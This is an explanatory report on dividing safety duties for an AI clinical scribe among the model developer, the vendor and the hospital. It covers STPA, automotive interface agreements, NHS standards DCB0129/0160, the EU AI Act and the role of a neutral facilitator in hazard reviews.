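STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller is a person, organisation or software system that gives commands, and it needs feedback about their results. Each controller relies on a process model, its picture of the system's current state. When that picture is wrong, a reasonable command can be dangerous.

The method has four steps.

1. **Losses and hazards.** The parties name the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury or a leak of private data. They then name the states of the whole system that could lead to those losses under bad conditions. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, for example, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming individual components at this point, because it narrows the search too early.
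2. **Control structure.** The group draws the controllers in order of authority. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. An arrow means only that a channel exists. People may still ignore a command, and feedback may be late or wrong.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the group asks in which circumstances it would lead to a hazard.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The group works out why a controller would take the unsafe action, or why a correct command might have no effect.

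Leveson and Thomas identify four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and illustrate them with the software that brakes an aircraft automatically:

- The controller does not take the action when the situation requires it. The software does not brake after landing.
- The controller takes the action when it is dangerous. The software brakes during take-off.
- The timing or order is wrong. The software brakes too long after touchdown.
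- The action stops too soon or lasts too long. The software releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed enough.

These types are said to cover every possibility. Braking by the wrong amount, or on one side only, is classed as an action that is dangerous to take.

In the fourth step, the group might ask why the software would not brake after landing. One answer is that the software uses wheel speed to detect a landing, and the wheels slide over a wet runway without turning fast enough. The software therefore treats the aircraft as still in the air. Adding a second sensor of the same kind would not help, because the first one measured the wheel speed correctly.

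As in a HAZOP, the analysis lists a failure even when a safeguard against it already exists. Leveson and Thomas would keep the software's failure to brake on the list even though the pilots can brake by hand, because that backup might not work when it is needed.

### The scribe's control structure

For the scribe, the group might start with one loss (harm to a patient) and one hazard (the record omits or misstates something that affects treatment). The dropped "mm-hm" is a possible cause of that hazard, so the group would leave it for the fourth step.

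The control structure runs from the developer down to the patient's record:

| Who controls what | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer → vendor's product | Replace the model; withdraw an old version; set conditions of use | Usage figures and the vendor's complaints |
| Vendor → hospital's use of the scribe | Release an update; change the template; issue instructions | Support requests and outage reports |
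| Hospital → clinician | Set appointment lengths; set the checking procedure; train staff; suspend the scribe | Incident reports and the share of notes approved |
| Clinician → patient's record | Correct a draft; approve it; reject it | The draft on the screen and the clinician's memory of the consultation |

A hospital may object to being drawn below its own supplier. It has power over the vendor because it can refuse to renew the contract or stop using the product, and the group can include those commands in the diagram. But the vendor decides what appears on the doctor's screen, and the developer decides which model the vendor can use. The group need not argue about this for long. Leveson and Thomas note that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference, because if the group fails to identify a message as a command, it will find that message later when it looks for missing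 feedback.

Drawing the control structure can reveal problems before any further analysis. Here the feedback becomes less informative at each level. The clinician sees the note, the hospital's managers see how many notes doctors approve, and the vendor sees requests for help. The developer sees only usage figures, which would look much the same if half the notes omitted an allergy. The developer and the hospital also have no direct channel between them.

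### Replacing the model and approving a note

The group can now apply the four types of unsafe action to two commands, one at the top of the structure and one at the bottom.

| How the action is unsafe | The developer replaces the model | The clinician approves a note |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The developer keeps a model in service after finding that it sometimes drops the word "no" | The doctor leaves a correct note unapproved, so a colleague cannot see the allergy the next morning |
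| Taken when dangerous | The new model leaves out questions that have no recorded answer | The note omits the allergy |
| Wrong time or order | The vendor has not yet tested its template with the new model | The patient mentions an allergy at the door, after the doctor has approved the note |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The developer withdraws the old model before the vendor can switch back | The doctor stops reading after the first screen |

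Strictly, the last row applies only to actions that take time, and replacing a model and clicking "approve" are both momentary. The group therefore looked at keeping the old model available and reading the draft, two related actions that do take time.

Each entry describes the real situation, regardless of what the controller believes. "The doctor approves a note that she wrongly believes is complete" would mix the unsafe action with its cause. The reasons for her mistake belong in the loss scenarios.

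In the scribe example, the doctor approves a note without the allergy because the draft gives no sign of a gap. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem in aircraft, where a wheel-speed reading of zero can be correct even though the aircraft is still moving on locked wheels. The remedy is the one the HAZOP group found, a line in the draft that says "allergies: no answer recorded".

STPA adds more when the group moves up a level and asks why the hospital leaves doctors so little time. Managers conclude that the checking procedure works because doctors approve every note, but doctors may be approving notes they haven't read. The HAZOP worksheet already calls for the hospital to compare a sample of notes with recordings, and this comparison would also give managers their first real evidence of whether the check works.

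Giving the doctors the feedback they lack may work better than telling them to be more careful. Leveson and Thomas recount how pilots kept breaking the brake pedals in a flight simulator at the University of Graz, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots pressed harder and for longer. Giving the pilots the missing cue was a better solution than retraining them or buying stronger pedals.

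### From a missing message to a duty

Suppose the developer replaces a model that recorded an unanswered question about allergies as "allergies discussed, answer unclear". The new model writes shorter notes and leaves this out. It does well in the developer's tests because its notes still match the transcripts. The vendor checks that the template works and releases the update.

In the clinic, doctors who notice a missing allergy type it in. The fix takes a few seconds, so they do not report the omission. Nobody has told them about the new model, and each doctor assumes the omission was a one-off. Their corrections stay in the hospital's record system. The developer receives no complaints, concludes that the replacement went well, and trains the next model to be even briefer.

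Two messages are missing here. News of the replacement does not reach the clinic, and information about the corrections does not reach the developer. Both messages have to pass through the vendor. Someone has to send each message, and someone has to act on it. The group could divide the work like this:

- **Developer:** give the vendor four weeks' notice of a replacement, describe known changes in how the model writes, and keep the old version available until the vendor has finished testing.
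- **Vendor:** test the new model on transcripts with unanswered questions, tell the hospital's safety officer the date of the change, and pass on to the developer any problems that seem to come from the model.
- **Hospital:** count how often doctors add or change allergies, medicines and symptoms before and after that date, and send the counts to the vendor.

Counts would also let the hospital share what it has learned without sending patients' notes to another company.

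The group still needs to decide what action these duties should lead to and who will take it. Leveson and Thomas point out that feedback can go to people who cannot act on it. If the hospital's figures go to the vendor's general support inbox, the new channel does nothing in practice. The group could agree that when corrections to allergies double, a named person at the vendor must switch back to the old model within a day and investigate.

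If the vendor refuses, perhaps because running two models costs too much, the hospital could instead play the same test recordings to the scribe every week and check the notes for changes. That would be a weaker safeguard, since a test set covers only the problems its makers expected. If no firm accepts the duty, the hazard log should list the hazard as open and without an owner, and the hospital can decide whether to use the product anyway. Writing "all parties" in the owner column would hide the gap because, as Leveson and Thomas observe, nobody is responsible for safety when everyone is.

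In large American defence projects, a main contractor may coordinate this work through a standing group of safety managers from all its subcontractors, who report unresolved problems and share their findings. The scribe's vendor is best placed to convene such a group because it has contracts with the other two firms.

The links between the steps help again when something changes. Leveson and Thomas say that most accidents follow a change, and that firms often skip the safety assessment for a planned change when the assessment is too much work. STPA links each scenario to an unsafe action, a hazard and a loss. When the developer announces a new model, the group can start with the scenarios that involve the model, though it should also ask whether the new version adds any commands or removes any feedback.

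### The cost of STPA and its blind spots

STPA can produce a large number of scenarios, even for a small system. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe actions, four for each control action, and 320 loss scenarios, four for each unsafe action. At the same rates, the 13 commands in the scribe's control structure would give up to 52 unsafe actions and 208 scenarios. Some combinations will make no sense, but the group would still have to choose where to begin.

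The fourth step of STPA, building scenarios, is the least mechanical. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to construct them, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers spot gaps.

STPA has no equivalent of the RPN or the action priority. Leveson and Thomas distrust estimates of likelihood for software and for new designs, where past failure rates are little help in predicting future ones. They suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to. This avoids false precision, but almost everything in the scribe's analysis leads to the same loss, harm to a patient. The group would need another way to decide what to do first, such as the hospital's counts of corrections.

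A control structure also leaves out purely physical relations, such as how a fire would spread between neighbouring machines. This is a minor gap when analysing a scribe but a serious one when analysing a chemical plant.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison made, STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found, plus others, at lower cost. This claim needs independent support, because they are the method's leading developers and teachers, and they cite presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops for some of the comparisons.

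| | HAZOP | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | What each step should do | The parts and their functions | The losses that the parties want to prevent |
| **Information needed** | A settled design, with people who can explain its intent and its use | A list of parts, known failures and current controls, with a basis for the three scores | Who decides what, which commands they give and what feedback they receive; an early design is enough |
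| **What it finds best** | Missing, extra or wrong material or data at a particular step | Failures of single components, and which to deal with first | Sound decisions based on wrong or missing information, including gaps between firms |
| **What it tends to miss** | Combinations of deviations in different nodes | Harm without a failed part, and combinations of failures | Physical effects such as a spreading fire, and how often a scenario will occur |
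| **Scribe example** | The draft reports an examination that never took place | The noise filter removes short replies | The developer never learns that doctors are correcting the new model's notes |

The group reviewing the scribe does not have to apply all three methods to everything. It could draw the control structure in its first session, since that requires no detailed design and may show that an important person is missing from the room. A HAZOP would then suit the node where the draft reaches the clinician. The vendor's engineers could do most of the FMEA of the speech recognition on their own, as long as the hospital supplies the severity and detection scores.

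## How safety duties are divided and written down

In an interface agreement, the supplier and customer record who does which safety task and what information they exchange. This helps prevent misunderstandings about what each party has agreed to do. For example, when the group reviewing the scribe writes "vendor" next to an action, the vendor's engineer may think his firm has agreed to write some software. The hospital's safety officer may think the vendor will now answer for missing allergies, and the vendor's lawyer may fear having to pay for them.

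### Four meanings of "responsibility"

A party can be responsible for a safety task by doing it, by answering for whether it was done properly, by holding the information it requires, or by paying compensation if it fails and someone is hurt.

For the check of a draft note, all four can differ. The clinician reads and corrects the draft. The hospital answers for the check as a whole because it sets the procedure and the length of appointments. The vendor holds information that would make the check easier, such as which words had low confidence scores in the speech recognition. If an error harms a patient, the hospital may well have to pay, even if the software caused it. NHS England explains that an NHS organisation can owe its patients a "non-delegable duty" of care, which remains whatever its suppliers have promised. The organisation can still take legal action against the supplier, but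 there is little case law on such claims.

The duties for testing the scribe with a new model are divided differently. The vendor runs the tests and is accountable for them, but only the developer knows what has changed in the model. A hazard log with a single "owner" column can't record this division, so the group needs to specify which kind of responsibility "owner" means in each entry.

### The car industry's interface agreement

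A driver-assistance system may combine a camera, a radar, a processing unit, brakes and an engine, with control units from several suppliers. The industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018), a manufacturer and its suppliers comply with the standard jointly, and they agree on responsibilities for every phase from the first concept to decommissioning. They record the division in a Development Interface Agreement, or DIA. The same requirements apply at each level of the supply chain, including subcontractors of subcontractors. (Oil companies and their drilling contractors write a comparable "bridging document", as BP and Transocean did for the Macondo well.)

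Gerstmayr (2014), in *DIA und die Schnittstelle zwischen OEM und Lieferant*, a set of slides from a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, lists what a DIA had to contain under the standard's first edition:

- a safety manager on each side;
- the joint tailoring of the safety work, meaning which of the standard's activities the project needs and in what form;
- the activities that each firm will carry out, and the departments or people responsible for them;
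- the work products (documents and other results) that the firms will exchange;
- safety targets, including the required Automotive Safety Integrity Level, a grade from A to D in which D demands the greatest reduction of risk;
- the supporting processes and tools, and how the two firms' versions of them fit together.

The standard's example shows how two firms reach such an agreement. The customer proposes a draft. The supplier replies with the qualifications of its safety team, its internal rules and tools, and its preliminary plans. The customer asks about any gaps in skills, the supplier revises its answers, and both firms accept the result. A hospital that followed this process would learn before signing whether the vendor employs anyone trained in clinical safety.

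A supplier that writes the hazard analysis must give it to the customer for verification. Both firms must agree to the functional safety concept, which is the plan for controlling the system's hazards. The DIA also names who will validate the finished system in the vehicle.

Much of the everyday content of a development interface agreement concerns documents. Frese, Hatebur and colleagues describe the practice at Ford, where Frese works, in *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management*. For each document, the agreement states who is responsible for it, whether the other firm receives a copy or may only read it on site, whether that firm sees a full or a short version, when it sees it, and how closely it reviews it. They suggest also listing the documents the firms will not exchange. They report using their approach successfully in pilot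 projects at Ford, but do not compare those projects with others.

Applied to the scribe, part of such an agreement might look like this:

| Document | Written by | Who sees it, and how | When | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's hazard log | Vendor | The hospital receives a full copy | Before first use and with each release | The safety officer approves every row that relies on clinicians |
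| Tests of the model on incomplete transcripts | Developer | The vendor reads them on site; the hospital receives a summary | Four weeks before a new model goes live | The vendor checks selected results |
| Procedure for checking notes | Hospital | The vendor receives a full copy | Before first use and when timetables change | The vendor compares it with its own safety claims |
| Counts of corrected allergies and medicines | Hospital | The vendor receives totals, without patients' notes | Every month | A named engineer investigates any doubling |
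| Details of the model's training data | Developer | Nobody outside the developer | Never | None |

The vendor can promise the summary in the second row only if its own agreement with the developer allows it. The last row shows what the hospital will have to manage without.

Frese and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 does not prescribe how to split the technical work. Gerstmayr suggests dividing it by parts, functions, phases of the safety lifecycle and stages of development. If the work on the scribe were divided by parts alone, the vendor would be responsible for speech recognition and the hospital for checking notes, but nobody would be responsible for getting allergies into the record. If a row were added for the function "record allergies", each firm would have to state what it contributes.

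The AI industry would also need a standard with a wider scope than the carmakers' ISO 26262, which does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a noise filter that removes a quiet "mm-hm" may be working as its designers intended.

### Components built for an unknown vehicle

A DIA suits suppliers who build to order, but many components, such as operating systems and software libraries, are developed before the supplier knows which car they will go into. The standard calls such a component a safety element out of context, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) includes worked examples for a whole system, a hardware component and a software component. The supplier has to make assumptions about the future vehicle, called assumptions of use. Its safety claim depends on them, and the customer must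 make them true. The standard's requirements for interface agreements do not apply to off-the-shelf components developed this way, but somebody has to validate the assumptions in the real vehicle.

Some suppliers refuse DIAs for such products. For one family of microcontrollers, Texas Instruments (2022) "does not accept DIAs with system integrators" because the parties share no development work. The integrator, the firm that builds the chip into a larger system, receives a safety manual, a safety analysis report and a safety report, and does the remaining safety work itself.

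The developer of the scribe's model is in a similar position to a chipmaker. It sells one model to thousands of customers and may refuse to negotiate a separate agreement with each. The scribe's vendor would then need at least written assumptions of use from the developer. These would protect the vendor less than they protect a chip buyer, because the developer can replace a model it hosts, while a chip stays the same after purchase.

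Assumptions pass down the chain, and each customer has to check the ones it receives. Suppose the developer assumes that transcripts are complete, but the vendor knows that its speech recognition drops short replies, so the assumption does not hold. The vendor has to mark the gaps in the transcript, or ask the developer how the model behaves with them, before making any safety claim to the hospital.

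The vendor's own assumptions need wording that lets the hospital find out whether they are false. "A clinician reviews the output" would be true of a doctor who glances at twelve notes and clicks "approve all". The vendor could write instead:

- The clinician who saw the patient reads the whole draft before the next patient comes in.
- The timetable allows at least five minutes for this. (Editing took nearly that long in the simulations cited earlier.)
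- The microphone picks up both speakers in every room where the hospital uses the scribe.
- The consultation is in a language that the vendor has tested.

A hospital that reads this list may have to admit that its clinics allow only two minutes for the check. It can lengthen the appointments, leave those clinics out of the deployment, or reject the assumption. If it rejects the assumption, the vendor must find another safeguard or withdraw the safety claim for those clinics. Signing the list without changing anything would be worse than having no list, because the vendor would then rely on a check that the hospital knows is not happening.

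### England's paired standards

The two sets of safety documents mentioned earlier follow a pair of English standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy them. Each side keeps a hazard log and writes a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Each also has a clinical safety officer, who reviews the risks, makes sure somebody manages them before the system goes into use, and signs off the system. At present, the officer must be a registered health or care professional.

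The pairing lets the hospital start from the vendor's safety case and add what is particular to its own clinics. It also gives each party a named counterpart, much as a DIA does. The two files can still be inconsistent. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2026) finds that people interpret two columns of NHS England's hazard-log template, "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls", in many different ways. (Safehand is a consultancy that teaches courses on the standards, where it says the question always comes up.) If the vendor counted the clinician's check when scoring the risk of a missing allergy and the hospital did not, their logs would show different scores for a hazard they agreed about. An interface agreement could define both columns.

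The standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018. NHS England consulted on revising them from 29 June to 11 September 2026, in the *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. It calls the standards mandatory on the consultation page, but says more precisely in the accompanying background paper that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which is weaker than having to comply. Parliament has since created stronger powers. Since July 2025 the law has allowed information standards with which organisations "must comply", and since February 2026 it has allowed the same duty for IT providers. NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers.

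Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and other experts. All the groups wanted to keep mandatory requirements, and they found no existing standard that could replace these two. They asked for stricter rules where the risk is high and more flexibility elsewhere. They consistently said that the current ways of securing compliance were insufficient. Three of the gaps they named directly affect the scribe: the governance of AI, interactions between complex systems, and ways for organisations to work together on safety.

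The background paper is only a summary and does not give the number of participants or how many held each view. But the gaps match a problem the scribe's group would face. A developer that sells a general-purpose language model probably does not count as a manufacturer of a health IT system, so neither standard clearly covers it, and the vendor has to account for the model in its own safety case. In its questionnaire, NHS England asks whether the standards should cover integration with third-party systems and accountability for risks that can pass between systems. It also asks whether the implementation guidance should cover AI. NHS England plans to publish a response before revising the standards.

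### What the scribing guidance asks of each side

Version 3 of NHS England's guidance on AI scribes applies this division to the products themselves. It links to a national registry of suppliers, which adds its own requirements.

| Subject | Supplier | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Safety documents | Complete the DCB0129 documents | Assign a clinical safety officer, complete the DCB0160 documents and ask for the supplier's safety case report |
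| Errors and omissions | Supply evidence of accuracy | Ensure that users review and approve each output before anyone acts on it; audit notes and review incident reports |
| Performance over time | Explain how it monitors and reports performance | Collect and analyse its own data, independently of the supplier |
| New functions | Consider whether a change calls for a new regulatory assessment | Review whether a change alters the product's regulatory status |
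| Use beyond the intended purpose | Build in safeguards, and state the intended use clearly in the usage policy | Train staff in approved uses |

The guidance also suggests comparing the performance the supplier reports with what the hospital observes, which would reveal a model that does well in the supplier's tests but badly in one clinic.

Suppliers on the registry certify themselves. NHS England carries out only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete, and it does not endorse the products. A hospital that skipped its own review because a supplier was listed would be relying on the supplier's own claims.

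Hospitals can also take on responsibility by adapting a product. The guidance advises them to cover this in the contract, and gives the example of a hospital that develops its own templates. If such a template has an examination heading that the model fills in without evidence, as in the HAZOP worksheet, the vendor could fairly argue that it did not write or test the heading.

### The division of duties in the EU AI Act

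The AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, which for the scribe would be the vendor. The developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the hospital is the deployer.

It is unclear whether a scribe counts as high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain the two routes into that category in *Regulating AI Agents*. A system can qualify because it is, or is part of, a product that certain EU safety laws already regulate, or because its intended use falls into one of eight listed areas, such as access to education. A scribe that only drafts notes may meet neither test, while one that suggests treatments could be high-risk as a medical device. In June 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated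 products. A hospital therefore cannot rely on these duties yet, but a contract it signs now may still be running when they begin.

According to the European Commission's summary of Article 25 on its AI Act help site, a deployer or another firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The original provider then no longer has the provider's duties but must cooperate with the new provider.

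The 2026 amendment sets out what that cooperation involves when a system's purpose changes. As Gardhouse and colleagues summarise it, the original provider must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted technical access for testing. None of this applies if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The exception is understandable, since a firm cannot support every use it has forbidden. But it lets the firm that knows most about a system's failures avoid disclosing them by adding a sentence to its terms.

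Article 25(4) comes closest to requiring an interface agreement. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to specify in writing the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) counts models among these components, so the duty would cover the vendor's agreement with the developer. What is necessary depends on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", as activeMind.legal quotes the article, which leaves the two firms much room to disagree. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reports that, during negotiations on the amendment, parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. Firms drafting an agreement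 will need to check how much of this is in the final text.

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. For a high-risk scribe, the word "support" would matter most. A hospital could hardly claim to support its doctors' oversight if its timetable left them no time to read the drafts, although the article does not mention time.

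### What a contract can and cannot change

The hospital would not become the "provider" of the scribe under the AI Act just because the vendor's standard terms called it that. The Act's definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* reproduces, depends on what a firm does. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. The vendor did those things with the scribe.

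Firms cannot reassign a statutory duty by contract because the duty protects patients and gives regulators someone to hold to account, while a contract binds only the parties that sign it. If firms could reassign such duties, the one with the most bargaining power would pass them to the one with the least. The non-delegable duty of an English hospital rests on similar reasoning. The vendor may promise to reimburse the hospital, but the patient made no agreement with the vendor and can still claim against the hospital.

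The Act makes one allowance for contracts. Its rule on firms that put their own name on somebody else's high-risk system applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*. A hospital that sold the scribe to other clinics under its own brand could therefore agree with the vendor that the vendor would keep carrying out the provider's duties. It is less clear how far this would protect the hospital from a regulator if the vendor failed to do so, and a cautious hospital would not rely on it.

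Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft European Commission guidelines under which the provider of a general-purpose system cannot avoid high-risk status just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The system still counts as high-risk if the provider's other materials show that those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

Within these limits, a contract can assign the testing, require notice of changes, grant access to documents and specify which firm reimburses the other.

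### Giving duties to those who can perform them

Many of these arrangements reflect the principle that a duty should go to the party with the knowledge and power to perform it. This principle is harder to apply than it sounds.

Often no single party has all the information a safety duty requires. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with developers and compliance staff at an Italian bank on a hypothetical system for screening job applicants. Under the AI Act, the firm that builds such a system on another company's model bears the final responsibility for compliance. But the model's developer holds some of the evidence the firm needs, and if that evidence is missing, the organisation using the system also finds it harder to oversee. The study analyses the law and one example, so it cannot show how often firms fail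 to get what they need. In such a case, the parties also have to make whoever holds the information responsible for passing it on. Moving responsibility for compliance to the developer would not help, because the developer does not know how the recruitment system uses its model.

The power to perform a duty must also exist in practice. A clinician with twelve drafts waiting at the end of the day is poorly placed to catch an omission, even if she is the ideal person on paper. Before the group gives her the duty, it should ask what she would need to perform it and who can provide that. Here, it is the hospital's managers.

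The principle can also reward ignorance. A vendor that never measures how many short replies its software drops could say that it knows too little to take responsibility for them. The group should therefore ask who could get the information most easily. The vendor can run test recordings through its software in an afternoon, while the hospital would have to compare hundreds of notes with recordings.

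A supplier that knows about a fault and can fix it has little reason to hurry if it pays nothing for leaving the fault in place. Gardhouse and colleagues cite American policy experience in which software suppliers shifted risk management onto end users, who had less practical control. A contract can help by making the firm that controls a fault pay for some of the resulting harm. That firm need not be the one that compensates the patient first, because a patient should not have to find out which of three firms caused an omission before receiving any money.

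Finally, two parties may be able to perform the same duty. The vendor and the hospital could each run the same test recordings every week. Running them twice might catch more faults, but each party might also stop because it assumes the other is still running them. The agreement should name one of them as responsible for the result.

### Three hazards of the scribe

The group can now allocate three hazards in all four senses.

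| Hazard | Carries out the safeguards | Answers for them | Holds the information | Pays if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An approved note omits an allergy | Vendor marks unanswered questions; hospital provides time to read; clinician checks | Hospital, for the approved note; vendor, for the marking | Clinician, vendor and developer | Hospital first, with a possible claim against the vendor |
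| The clinic is using a new model and nobody at the hospital knows | Developer gives notice; vendor tests and informs; hospital watches corrections | Vendor | Developer | Hospital first; the contracts and the courts settle the rest |
| A prompt makes the scribe suggest diagnoses | Vendor blocks such prompts; hospital controls shared templates | Vendor, for the block; hospital, for its templates | Vendor and hospital | Depends on who made the suggestion possible and who acted on it |

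No firm alone can control the hazard of an allergy being omitted from a patient's note, so the group gives each firm duties it can perform. The hospital is responsible for the approved note because only it can bring together the patient, the clinician and the record. The vendor is responsible for ensuring that the draft visibly marks any question with no recorded answer. The developer must tell the vendor how the model treats such gaps. The hospital also accepts the assumption of use that doctors read each draft before the next patient comes in. If an audit shows that they don't, the hospital must tell the vendor, because the vendor's safety case depends on that assumption.

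The vendor is responsible for making sure that no model change arrives without warning, because only the vendor deals with both the developer and the hospital. The agreement could say that, by default, the vendor does not switch models until the hospital's safety officer has acknowledged the notice. This rule needs an exception for emergencies. If the developer discovers that the current model sometimes drops the word "no", waiting for the officer's acknowledgement would leave patients at risk. In that case the vendor could switch at once, inform the hospital the same day and ask doctors to take extra care with their drafts.

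If a developer refuses to promise any notice, the vendor cannot honestly promise it to the hospital, and the hazard log should record this. The hospital's own weekly test then becomes the main safeguard, with the weaknesses described earlier.

A doctor adds "list the likely diagnoses" to her AI scribe's template as a memory aid, although diagnosis is outside the scribe's intended purpose. The scribe's suggestion appears in the note, and a colleague later takes it for the doctor's own conclusion. The developer could train its model to refuse such requests, but other customers may legitimately use the model in diagnostic products. The vendor is responsible for blocking the request because it knows the scribe's intended purpose and controls the instructions that surround the doctor's prompt. NHS England likewise expects suppliers to have safeguards against prompts that ask for diagnoses, particularly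 if the product is not registered as a medical device.

The hospital's duties depend on what it approves. If one doctor experiments with a template, the hospital needs to provide training and a working block. If managers copied her template to every clinic, the hospital might be changing the product's intended purpose. Under the AI Act, it could then become the provider of a high-risk system, with far heavier duties than a deployer has.

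This hazard also complicates the safeguard against the omitted allergy. In its guidance, NHS England asks suppliers to minimise the risk that users instruct a scribe to "identify missing consultation components". The line "allergies: no answer recorded" reports what happened in the conversation, while "You have not asked about allergies" assesses the consultation and may take the scribe beyond its purpose. The vendor should settle the wording with a regulatory specialist before building the feature. The group should record the reason for it in the hazard log so that nobody later rewrites the line to sound more helpful.

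## What a neutral facilitator does and how neutral one can be

Somebody has to chair the sessions where the vendor and the hospital review the scribe's hazards and divide the duties. In many rows of the worksheet, either the hospital could lengthen its appointments or the vendor could change its software, and each would save money if the other made the change. A chair from either organization would therefore have a financial interest in the outcome.

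### Preparing and running a session

Haugen and Rausand make the leader responsible for defining the scope, choosing the team and planning the study. An outside facilitator can't order the vendor to send a particular engineer, but can ask whether the engineer it proposes has worked on this version of the product. In *Common Mistakes When Conducting a HAZOP and How to Avoid Them*, Trujillo, Kessler and Gaither advise the leader to estimate how long the study will take from a preliminary count of nodes, because managers often set a schedule that leaves too little time for discussion. The facilitator also has to tell participants to read the documents beforehand, so that nobody comes to the meeting to learn how the system works.

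During the session, the facilitator mostly asks questions and keeps the team from taking shortcuts. Teams like to skip guide words, saying they already know the worst consequence and have a safeguard against it. Trujillo and colleagues admit that skipping often loses nothing, but the study is meant to find the occasional scenario that nobody expected. They also warn against working from a template or the study of a similar project. A vendor with forty hospital customers will probably arrive with a finished worksheet, and the facilitator should keep it closed until the group has worked through the node on its own.

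The facilitator needs to challenge claimed safeguards in the same way. According to Trujillo and colleagues, a procedure doesn't count as a safeguard against a problem caused by someone failing to follow it. So the group can't enter "hospital's checking procedure" as a safeguard in the row where the doctor approves a draft unread. Alarms that often go off for trivial reasons are also weak safeguards, because people learn to ignore them. If the scribe printed "no answer recorded" under every heading that a consultation didn't cover, doctors would soon stop noticing the line about allergies.

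Some participants will know things and not say them. The junior staff Whitty and Foord describe stayed quiet even after the chairman had overruled their manager, so an invitation to speak may not be enough. The facilitator could talk to each participant alone before the first session, or ask the clinicians how they check notes and only then ask their manager how they are supposed to.

Design debates are the opposite problem, because the vendor's designer might spend forty minutes on where the allergy line should appear. Unless the solution is obvious, the facilitator records the action and who will take it, then moves on. Making the group work forward from each deviation also helps when a hospital proposes again, as a safeguard, a feature it failed to get into its contract.

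Finally, the facilitator reads the entries back to the group. An entry such as "Vendor: consider improving the handling of allergies" is too vague to check. Trujillo and colleagues want each recommendation to start with a definite action and include the reason for it, such as "print 'allergies: no answer recorded', so that the doctor can see the gap". If the group can't agree, both opinions go into the record for somebody to investigate later. For example, the hospital may want the software to block approval until the doctor fills the gap, while the vendor expects doctors to type anything that gets them past the block. The facilitator makes sure that the log shows both views and names the person who will settle the question, but doesn't have to decide who is right.

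### Jobs that belong to somebody else

Several other people do work that looks like the facilitator's. (HAZOP texts often call the recorder a "scribe", a name that would cause confusion here.)

| Role | What this person does about the missing allergy | Why the facilitator should not do it too |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder | Writes down the causes, consequences and agreed actions, and drafts the report | It is hard to type and notice who has stopped talking |
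| Technical expert | Explains why the noise filter removes "mm-hm" | A chair who supplies an answer may start defending it |
| Auditor | Checks a year later whether doctors read the drafts | The facilitator would be judging a plan that they helped to make |
| Mediator | Helps the vendor and the hospital settle who pays for the new software | A deal that satisfies both firms may leave the hazard in place |
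| Person who accepts the risk | Decides whether the hospital may use the scribe with the risk that remains | Someone who wants the scribe in use by Monday has a reason to keep the log short |

The mediator is the easiest of these to confuse with a facilitator, since both sit between two firms and try to stay neutral. But a mediator's work is finished when the parties agree. The vendor and the hospital could quickly agree to write "clinician checks the note" in every row, because it requires nothing of the vendor and lets the hospital start using the product. A facilitator has to keep those rows open even when both firms are content, because the patient isn't there to object.

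### Four kinds of independence

In their slides, Haugen and Rausand define an independent leader as someone with no responsibility for the process or for the performance of operations. This excludes the scribe's designer and the manager of the clinics that use it. But it allows a safety engineer who works on another of the vendor's products, even though that engineer's boss would still prefer that the review assign the vendor few actions.

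Independence from the design is therefore different from independence from each party's management, which means that neither firm can promote, discipline or dismiss the facilitator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for auditors of AI companies. It considers a company's internal audit department not independent enough to give credible assurance on its own, even if the department is separate from the product teams.

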